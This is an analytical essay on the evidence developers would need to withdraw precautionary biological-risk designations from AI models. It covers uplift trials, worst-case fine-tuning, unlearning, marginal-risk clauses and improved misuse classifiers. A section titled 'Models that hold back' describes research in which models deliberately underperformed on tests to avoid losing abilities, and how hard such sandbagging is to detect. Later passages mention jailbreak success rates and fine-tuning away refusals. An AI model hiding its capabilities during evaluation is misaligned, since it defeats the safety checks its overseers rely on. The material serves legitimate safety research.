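The group with access to the models also did better on some smaller measures. It finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. However, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so people who used them ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

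### What the null result leaves open

The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had assumed when planning the trial that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group would complete the core sequence. At the success rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

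The trial is still fair evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. Nine people completed the sequence, four with the models and five without. That split is about 2.4 times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the odds of completion, and about six times as likely as if they tripled them. In the worked example of the decision rule, one reassuring study counted for a factor of five and was not enough.

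These figures could support an argument for withdrawing Opus 4's designation. Opus 4 was among the models available from the first day, and the participants resembled the people described in the CBRN-3 threshold, who have a basic technical background. The upper end of the estimate for a typical task is 2.62, just below the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 2.8 applied to a score for a whole plan, while the 2.62 applies to success on one task. If a model made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The researchers' estimate for the core sequence is lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This suggests that the gains don't multiply in this way, though a much longer project might give them more chances to.

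Participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. Some barely used them, and 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, although the models could have checked pictures for signs of trouble. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have changed much, though more skilful use might have. The researchers conclude that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, especially if someone builds better tools around the models.

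The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. Each person worked alone for eight weeks, but the CBRN-3 threshold also covers groups, which could spend longer on the work. Participants could switch freely between models, so the trial gives no separate result for Opus 4 or any other model, whereas the threshold decision has to be about one model.

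In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), one of the researchers writes that he thinks the result shows that the biological risk from current AI is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But he argues that such trials can't be the only basis for judging risk, because they may underestimate what people can do outside them. He would treat them as the leading source of evidence among several.

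*LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the trial's focus on novices, arguing that help for experts matters more and will come first. That is a good point about thresholds that concern trained teams, such as Anthropic's for novel weapons. But a threshold like CBRN-3 concerns novices, so the trial tested the right people for it.

The trial also bears on an older dispute about hands-on skill. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper published before the trial's results, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments generally rely too much on the idea that written instructions can't convey laboratory skill. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to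 keep cells alive without a teacher or an AI model, a far better result than the researchers expected on a task that supposedly depends on such skill. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence. A developer that wants to rely on skill as a barrier would have to specify the skill and show that novices lack it.

### A trial that could support a withdrawal

To support withdrawing a designation, a trial has to rule out an effect, whereas most trials aim to detect one. This requires publishing a margin in advance and showing that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Suppose the margin is a success rate 2.8 times that of the control group, and 6.6 per cent of the control group succeeds, as in the Active Site trial. If the model gives no help, the trial needs about 210 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of excluding the margin. If the model multiplies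 the success rate by 1.4, the trial needs about 400 in each group, because the true effect is closer to the margin.

A trial needs far fewer participants when more of them can complete the task. If 30 per cent of the control group completed it, about 60 people in each group would be enough even for a model that helps by a factor of 1.4. Giving participants more time, or choosing tasks that a fair number of novices can finish, might therefore be a better use of money than recruiting hundreds more people. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials and larger pilot studies.

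Such a trial would also have to assign people to the designated model alone, with its safeguards off and the best tools available for it. Participants should know how to get good answers from the model, or their inexperience will make it seem less capable. If the threshold concerns experts, the participants would have to be experts. METR expects such a trial to be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

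The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed. It took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes a regular series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick tests that developers run on each model measure the right thing. A developer could use such a series to reassess an older model at modest extra cost, because adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are there.

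No developer appears to have changed a designation because of the 2025 trial, and METR's post names none that did. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy later in the month the results came out. The announcement described a laboratory trial, probably this one, as ambiguous, and Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI had decided early not to wait for such evidence. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, it says that it is investing in laboratory uplift studies of novices and putting safeguards in place in the meantime.

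The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters who saw the trial's results and each other's estimates came much closer to agreeing on the risk of a human-caused outbreak. They also said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of that risk. A forecast like that could help a developer choose its margin.

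In September 2026 the Florida radio station WDBO quoted a report in which Anthropic said that Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This does not settle whether Opus 4 was below the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns people with only basic training. According to the same report, the safeguards on those models were aimed mostly at such people.

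### Worst-case fine-tuning

A second kind of evidence comes from researchers who try to make a model as dangerous as they can. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. Because published weights can't be recalled, the company needed to know how dangerous an attacker could make them.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with good technical skills and at most several million dollars' worth of computing power, who could retrain the larger gpt-oss model but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to near zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and data from specialists. Early experiments showed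 that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another model plant errors in existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

The researchers compared the retrained model with o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" in biology. The retrained model did slightly better than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. The two models scored about the same on average across four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The retrained model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

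OpenAI repeated the exercise for cybersecurity, and training helped very little. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and none of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures were general ones, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach, which training in hacking doesn't fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either area.

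This is much better evidence of a ceiling on the model's capability than an ordinary low score, because the testers had the weights, the company's best training methods and a reason to succeed. One weak point is that another team might do better. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

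The comparison with o3 also depends on the verdict that o3 itself is below the threshold. METR, which reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The fourth was the test on protocols, so the verdict seemed to depend heavily on it. In its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), METR says it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for a "High" designation and did not get them. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss is no more dangerous than o3, but they have to take OpenAI's word that o3 is below the threshold.

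METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask METR to judge the release. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine, including most of the urgent ones. Rechecking the protocol test revealed an error that had made earlier models look better than they were. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, needed OpenAI's approval for its account, and removed one reference at OpenAI's request.

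gpt-oss never had a designation to withdraw. The method could support withdrawing one from a model that scores modestly but was designated by association, such as a small model distilled from a dangerous one. It is less promising for models like Opus 4, which worried their developers because they scored well before anyone tried to make them more dangerous. Retraining can only raise those scores. The developer of such a model has to argue that high scores don't amount to real help, and only a trial with people can show that.

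### Models that hold back

All this evidence assumes that a model shows what it can do when asked, which would not hold if the model were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test, along with a document saying that a high score would lead the developer to remove the skill. Some of the models scored below their ability. The setting was artificial, but a model facing a review of its designation could be in a similar position.

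A dangerous model might hide its ability during testing, which limits how much low scores can prove. Suppose every harmless model scores low on a test, and so does one dangerous model in five. A low score is then five times as likely if the model is harmless. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability, that factor drops to about 3.6. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because a model that hides its ability once may hide it every time. If it does, no number of low scores can raise the factor above 10.

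Sandbagging, where a model performs below its actual ability, is difficult to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by Taylor, Black and colleagues in a team led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test of detection methods. One group of researchers prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and another group tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Tests that looked only at a model's answers failed when the model imitated a weaker one well. Methods that examined a model's internal workings were more promising but still made mistakes.

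Training worked better than inspection. When the second group trained the models on a single correct example of the task, those that had been deliberately underperforming recovered their full performance. Some of the other models improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This matters little for a decision about safeguards, because the developer mainly wants to know the highest score the model can get. The bigger limitation is that the method requires a correct example, and for the most dangerous tasks there may be none that a developer can safely produce or check.

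The gpt-oss method therefore tests both for ability that an attacker could add and for ability that the model has but doesn't show. Trials like Active Site's may also help with the second problem, because a model hiding its ability would have to give subtly poor advice to dozens of people for weeks, in conversations that look like ordinary requests for laboratory help. But a model that did so would produce the null result that a developer hopes for.

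For these reasons, a developer should have evidence about a model's behaviour before it relies on a low score. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. A finding like that doesn't rule out sandbagging, but it makes it less likely, so low scores can be stronger evidence. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a model would hide a dangerous capability it had, low scores could raise the odds that it is below the threshold by a factor of up to 100.

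### Removing the ability

A developer might also delete the dangerous knowledge and then show that it is gone. For an existing model, the available method is unlearning, and the results are poor. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have erased. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other erased facts that were not in the retraining data, so the information was evidently still in the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) reports that the best unlearning methods tested could be undone within 16 steps of further training.

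Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works much better than methods applied after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on such texts, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. Filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities, but they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

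A filter has to be thorough to have this effect. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets and removed some hazardous texts. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without these cuts, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, and a larger model might infer more of the missing information.

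Filtering the training data works best, but it produces a new model, so it cannot justify withdrawing the original model's designation. A company could release a filtered version for general use and keep the designated one for vetted biologists, but the designated model would be as dangerous as before. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose applying unlearning to a model and then training a new one to imitate it, which removes the suppressed knowledge more reliably than unlearning alone. This costs less than retraining on filtered data, but it also produces a new model that the developer would have to test separately.

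American rules on dangerous pathogens offer a precedent for exempting weakened versions. The federal select agent regulations control who may hold certain viruses, bacteria and toxins. Under section 73.3 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory can ask the health secretary to exclude a weakened strain, and must submit supporting scientific information. The secretary may grant the request after determining that the strain does not pose a severe threat to public health and safety. The government publishes the exclusion, which covers only that strain. If anyone then manipulates the strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, the rules apply to the resulting strain without a new listing decision.

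Two features of this arrangement would suit a model that its developer has weakened. The applicant supplies the evidence but someone else decides, and the exemption ends automatically when the danger returns. The second feature would be easy to copy for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, since the developer knows who is fine-tuning it and which tools it has. It would be of little use for published weights, because the developer can't see what people do with them, and retraining a model for a few hours is much easier than making a weakened pathogen dangerous again.

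### What a sufficient package might contain

A combination of the results described here might justify withdrawing a designation like Opus 4's if each result covered a weakness in the others, but no single one would.

The developer would first have to explain why the results that prompted the designation do not mean the model is above the threshold. For Opus 4, it might argue that novices who receive a good plan still fail in the lab, and it would then have to test that explanation directly.

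The main evidence would be an uplift trial of the designated model in which the whole interval for the estimated uplift falls below a margin published beforehand. Ideally, participants would be practised users of the model and have enough time to finish. If participants with the model make more progress on intermediate steps, as they did in Active Site's trial, the developer should report this even when final success rates are equal, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen.

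Fine-tuning the model, as was done for gpt-oss, would test for capabilities that the trial can't reveal. The developer would train the model on the dangerous tasks, give it good tools, and check whether its performance improves much. If it does, either the model was holding back or it is easy to improve, and in both cases the trial tested a weaker model than an attacker could have. This test matters most for decisions about the security of the weights, because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model, while users who can only reach it through the company's website can't.

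People outside the company would need to see the criteria as well as the results. METR's experience with gpt-oss shows how little a good review can establish when the threshold is secret. The number of reviewers also matters. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a September 2026 LessWrong post, examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for novel weapons. It observes that most of the case rested on human testing that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. Reversing an existing designation on so few opinions would be harder to defend than deciding not to designate a model, because some other experts would already have said the opposite.

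Finally, the developer would state what would bring the designation back, as the select agent rules do for a strain that regains its virulence. Such events could include much better tools for the model, or a new way of drawing out abilities that succeeds on similar models. Evidence from 2026 that a model is weak reflects what people could do with it in 2026, and may no longer hold while the model is still in use.

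## Evidence that the threat has changed

A precautionary designation depends on assumptions about the world as well as on test results. The developer assumes that the model removes an obstacle that had been stopping attackers, that attackers have no equally good model available, and that society is poorly placed to block or contain an attack. These conditions can change, so a designation could become unnecessary even if the model's test scores would be the same.

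In the decision rule described earlier, a developer keeps its safeguards while p × r × L is greater than C. New tests of the model change p, the probability that it is above the threshold. Changes in the threat affect L and r. The yearly harm from a dangerous model without safeguards, L, falls if fewer attacks would succeed or if they would do less damage. The share of that harm the safeguards prevent, r, falls if attackers can use a different model.

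### When other obstacles remain

A developer might conclude that its threat model (its account of how an attack would happen) was wrong. It might judge that the AI model gives the help that the threshold describes, but that attackers still fail because they lack laboratory skill, materials or an organisation that can keep a long project secret.

OpenAI lists the capability threshold separately from the associated risk. A model is "High" in biology if its help enables novices to create known threats. The associated risk is that biological terrorist attacks become significantly more likely and more frequent. A model could reach the threshold without creating that risk if, for example, people who managed to grow a pathogen could not spread it. OpenAI would have no grounds for withdrawing the designation, because the model would still be above the threshold. The threshold itself would be wrong,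 and OpenAI would need to move it for every model. If it cleared only one model, it would have to designate the next equally capable one under the same faulty rule.

A trial result can be evidence about a model or about the threat, and the two are easy to confuse. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI models completed the core sequence no more often than novices without them. If that happened because a particular model gave poor advice, the result is evidence about that model. If it happened because novices can't carry out good advice from any source, the result applies to every model that only gives advice, and the developer should redraw the threshold around whatever would overcome that obstacle, such as correcting a novice's technique from video.

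The remaining obstacle also has to be very large. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose a novice must pass all five and has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each. The chance of finishing is about 3 per cent. A model that raises the chance of passing two of the stages to 90 per cent and doesn't help with the other three raises the total to about 10 per cent, so the risk triples even though three obstacles remain. The argument is much stronger if 999 in 1,000 novices fail one of the remaining stages, because the total is then only about 1 in 5,000 even with the model's help.

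Records of misuse provide limited evidence about whether the threat has changed. Anthropic disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Some people do attempt biological misuse, but because Anthropic stopped them, we can't tell how far they would have got. Investigators could learn more by finding out what equipment, training and materials these people had. If almost none of them had access to a laboratory, that would be some evidence that getting access is a real obstacle.

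The strongest objection is that different attackers face different obstacles. Most novices in a trial lack laboratory skill, but a trained technician with a grievance may have the skill and lack only a plan, which the model would then provide. A threat model built around the average attacker leaves this person out, and one such person may be enough to carry out an attack. The obstacles can also shrink. OpenAI already tests whether a model can work directly with tools, for example by ordering materials online, so a developer that relies on materials being hard to get would have to recheck that claim whenever models or their tools improve.

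A developer could answer part of the objection by writing separate thresholds for novices and for skilled people. Anthropic came close to this in May 2026, when it rewrote its novel-weapons threshold around the scarcity of leading specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz repeated his worry that the new threshold covers only one path. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never adopt strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening them than companies now apply, especially when a pending event prompts the change. A developer could address some of this concern by revising its threat model between releases, when no particular model depends on the result.

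### When the same ability is available elsewhere

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's unprotected model, blocking the request may only send the attacker to that model. The developer would then be arguing to relax its safeguards, even though the designation would still be correct.

OpenAI's framework has an explicit clause for this case. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, under four conditions:

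- It must rigorously confirm that the situation has occurred.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to validate that claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety". It constrains OpenAI if the rival runs its model on its own servers behind weak filters, but hardly at all if the rival has published the weights, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and almost any filter is more protective than none. Yet safeguards on other models are most likely to be useless when a rival has published its weights, so the condition is weakest where OpenAI would have the best reason to use the clause.

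OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the marginal-risk clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a deployment's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes both this provision and the clause. The four conditions apply only to the clause, so a rival's lax practices could make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review without OpenAI having to announce it.

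However, rivals' models can't cause OpenAI to remove a whole category of risk from its framework, no matter how many reach the threshold. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. Another company's frontier model doesn't count as an existing tool.

### Anthropic's provisions on competitors

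In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. It might do so because its own models would then add little further risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic now describes its earlier policy as a commitment to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did, without mentioning the footnote.

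Version 3.4 gives competitors' behaviour more weight, but mostly in decisions about future models. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 weapons protections, with no exception for what rivals do, but does not promise to meet its more ambitious industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

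Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" limits the argument, at least as written, to risks that rivals could not be persuaded or compelled to reduce. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and protections with those of its competitors in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also discuss any benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

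If the argument plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it. GovAI described version 3.0 as requiring the extra approval whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, which would be a lower bar. The change log records no amendment on this point, so GovAI was probably summarising loosely. The difference matters because someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role. The policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also one of the two people who can approve a report without the board.

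Three other commitments depend on what competitors do. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. If a competitor has much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so.

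Unlike OpenAI's clause, which allows lower standards when others do badly, these commitments raise Anthropic's standards when others do well. But the commitment to delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is a kind of exit criterion that depends on how fast rivals are moving, so Anthropic could end the delay without new evidence that its own model was safe.

### Whether anyone has used these clauses

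No developer appears to have publicly lowered its safeguards by pointing to a competitor. OpenAI's clause requires public acknowledgement, so any proper use of it should be visible. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others press ahead "has not yet arisen". Its August 2026 Risk Report discussed both absolute and marginal risk, according to Mowshowitz, but discussing marginal risk does not mean relying on it. Anthropic argued that the absolute risk of its own models sabotaging its work was low, so it did not need a comparison with other developers.

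Comparisons with rivals have affected at least one release. Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss and compared it with o3 and other open-weight models. They concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier, and they reported that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI did not use the clause, because it had not designated gpt-oss and so had no required safeguards to lower. The case shows that a developer can make a marginal-risk argument before designating a model, when no public acknowledgement is required.

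### How far open models trail

Open-weight models as capable as OpenAI's are the best evidence for the marginal argument because nobody can recall them, so they raise the baseline permanently. By contrast, a company may fix a poorly protected hosted model next month, and OpenAI would then have lowered its own safeguards for a reason that no longer held.

Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, and the lag determines how long a closed model's safeguards are useful. Suppose a company plans to run a model for two years and open models take six months to match its dangerous abilities. Its safeguards are fully useful for six months and much less useful for the next eighteen. A short lag is therefore a reason to schedule an early review, not to release the model without safeguards. The marginal argument, that a model adds little risk beyond what open models already pose, doesn't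 apply to a company's newest model, which open models have not yet matched. It suits older models, such as Opus 4, whose designations nobody has reviewed.

The lag between open and closed models on general benchmarks is a poor guide to the lag in a dangerous field. Open developers can filter biology texts out of their training data, so an open model might equal a closed one in coding and still know much less virology. Outsiders can also retrain an open model on dangerous material, which could make its lag in that field shorter than its general lag. After retraining, OpenAI's gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests about four months after OpenAI had released o3. This is only one pair of models from one company, and OpenAI had not judged either to be "High".

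In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that testing should determine whether such models add risk, rather than a decision made in advance, and that the testing would have to be global to be effective. The same tests would show when an open-weight model had matched the dangerous capabilities of a designated model. A developer that wanted to relax its safeguards could test both models without safeguards, using the same dangerous-capability tests and equal elicitation effort, and publish the comparison.

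The substitution would also have to be nearly complete. In the earlier worked example, safeguards on a model that was 20 per cent likely to be dangerous prevented an average of $100 million of harm a year and cost $10 million. If 80 per cent of that harm would have happened anyway through another model, the safeguards still prevent $20 million and are worth keeping. They stop being worthwhile only when the figure reaches 90 per cent, or 98 per cent for a model that is certainly dangerous. Some attackers will lack the hardware or skill to run an open model, or won't know which one to choose, so a popular chatbot without safeguards would be more useful to them.

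Rival models may also have gained some of their abilities from the developer's own model through distillation, which means training on its outputs. Anthropic has reported disrupting this kind of misuse of Claude. A developer that relaxed its protections because rivals had caught up could help them catch up again.

### The race to the bottom

The main objection to the marginal argument is that every developer can use it. One company lowers its safeguards because a second has weak ones, and a third then cites both. Each can truthfully claim that it added little to the total risk. But if ten successive relaxations each raise the overall risk by 5 per cent, which a company might not consider meaningful, the risk ends up 63 per cent higher.

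OpenAI's rule about staying more protective than the rival would limit how far companies could lower their safeguards in response to one another. If every company followed it, each could go only to just above the level of the least protective company, which could not use the rule because it would have no less protective rival to cite. But the laxest developer would then set the standard for everyone, and a developer without a safety framework could set it very low.

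The rule also assumes that people can rank safeguards on a single scale. One company might have better classifiers while another checks its customers' identities more carefully. Each could sincerely regard the other as less protective and lower its own standard, giving the other a new reason to do the same. A published measure of protection, such as the hours skilled testers need to break through the safeguards, would make this harder.

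There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and that those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Companies have lawyers, regulators and a reputation to protect, so they may behave differently from participants in a game. The finding is still relevant to these clauses, because a developer losing customers to a laxer rival is the one most likely to look for a reason to relax its own safeguards.

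The reply to the objection is that if every attacker can download an equivalent model, the filters on a closed model protect nobody. They only obstruct biologists with legitimate questions and consume computing power. Keeping the filters to set an example burdens those users in order to influence other companies, which may ignore the example.

This reply is right about a safeguard that protects nobody, but given the 90 and 98 per cent figures, a developer could rarely establish that. Safeguards can also have benefits that a comparison with rivals leaves out. Classifiers help the developer see who is attempting misuse, and a company that keeps its protections has a stronger case when it asks governments to require them of everyone. The reply is a much better argument for removing the filters on one old model that an open model has clearly matched than for lowering the standard across a company.

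A common standard would remove much of the commercial pressure. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна) says that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose out commercially. OpenAI pointed out that in September it had stopped training and testing its most powerful models despite the competitive disadvantage. One company's willingness to pause doesn't show that others would follow, which is why OpenAI wants shared rules. If the rules applied to all leading developers, a developer would seldom need a marginal-risk clause, except for open models already in circulation or developers outside the agreement.

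### When society is better defended

A designation might also become unnecessary because attacks have become harder to carry out or easier to survive. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Software makers and their customers can fix flaws before attackers use them. Both defences could reduce the harm an AI model causes without changing what the model can do.

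OpenAI's framework leaves some room for this argument. It tracks only harms that are immediate or can't be remedied, so a good enough remedy could in principle take a slow-acting harm out of the framework. OpenAI's description of the "Critical" level in biology refers to the "few available societal safeguards" against a highly dangerous new agent. The company also promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness and cyber defence. Anthropic plans to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to novel weapons if a model crosses that threshold. Neither company has said how much these defences would have to improve before it lowered its own safeguards.

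The argument applies most naturally to cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same models as attackers. At the "High" level, OpenAI is concerned that a model may upset the balance between attack and defence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that increasingly capable models can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". In the same announcement, it said it could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra, so the benefit to defenders did not make it less cautious.

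To find out whether defences have improved, a developer could have testers use the same model, without its safeguards, to try to break into comparable, consenting organisations each year. If the testers were no less skilled than before but broke in less often, that would show that the defences had improved. To test DNA screening, they could submit harmless but disguised orders, prepared with the model's help, and count how many suppliers accepted them. A fall in real attacks would be weaker evidence, because the developer's own safeguards might have caused it.

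The useful measure in both cases is how easily an attacker can find a weak target, and how much damage follows. Averages would mislead, because if 95 per cent of suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for one of the other 5 per cent. Similarly, a hospital that takes a year to install an update remains vulnerable for that year even if most hospitals take a week. Testers would also have to repeat the exercise as models improve. In evading DNA screening, Claude Opus 4.8 beat a model that was more capable overall, which suggests that a defence can weaken without any change in the suppliers' procedures.

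The strongest objection to relying on outside defences is that the developer doesn't control them. A developer can inspect its own classifiers and repair them within days, but it can't order a DNA supplier to keep screening or stop a government from cutting the budget for disease surveillance. If an outside defence lapsed, the developer might not know until after an attack. A developer can also easily mistake a defence that society needs for one that already exists. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it argued partly that the problem required society-wide solutions, but it had not shown that those solutions were in place. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of the problem did require them, but answered that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

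Developers can't entirely avoid relying on outside defences, though, because any estimate of how much harm a model could do already depends on assumptions about hospitals, police and the security of other people's computers. It would be inconsistent to count these defences when setting a threshold and then ignore every later improvement in them. A reasonable compromise is to count only improvements that someone outside the company has measured, and to commit in advance to restoring the safeguards if the measurements worsen.

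Even large improvements might not be enough to justify relaxing the developer's safeguards. In the worked example, suppose that screening stopped 70 per cent of attacks and a faster medical response halved the damage from the rest. The expected harm that the safeguards prevent would fall from $100 million a year to $15 million, which is still more than their $10 million cost. If the medical response instead prevented three-quarters of the remaining damage, the figure would fall to $7.5 million and the developer could relax the safeguards.

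## Lifting restrictions when safeguards improve

A developer can relax the restrictions on a model if it has a better safeguard, one that stops the same attackers while getting in the way of fewer legitimate users. It can do this even if the model is as dangerous as before and the threat hasn't changed, and the model keeps its designation.

In the decision rule, a better safeguard lowers C, the yearly cost, and the developer has to show that r, the share of harm prevented, hasn't fallen too far. For a model that is 20 per cent likely to be dangerous, with L at $1,000 million, each percentage point of r prevents $2 million of expected harm a year. A new filter that cut the cost from $10 million to $2 million would break even if r fell by four points. If the model is certainly dangerous, each point is worth $10 million, and the same saving would cover a drop of less than one point. Anthropic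 has promised to keep its weapons safeguards at least equally robust, which on a strict reading allows no drop in r.

### More precise misuse filters

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it launched with Opus 4. Anthropic's announcement gave no figures for their computing use or wrongful refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of a set of artificial jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. In about 3,700 hours of attempts, four people got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

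In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| Measure | Early 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Attack testing by people | About 3,700 hours, one universal jailbreak | About 1,700 hours, one high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |

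The older version checked Claude's answers separately from the questions, so it could miss an answer that looks harmless out of context. A classifier that reads both together resists attacks better but uses much more compute. Anthropic therefore screens every exchange with a detector that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute, and runs the classifier only on the few exchanges the detector flags as suspicious.

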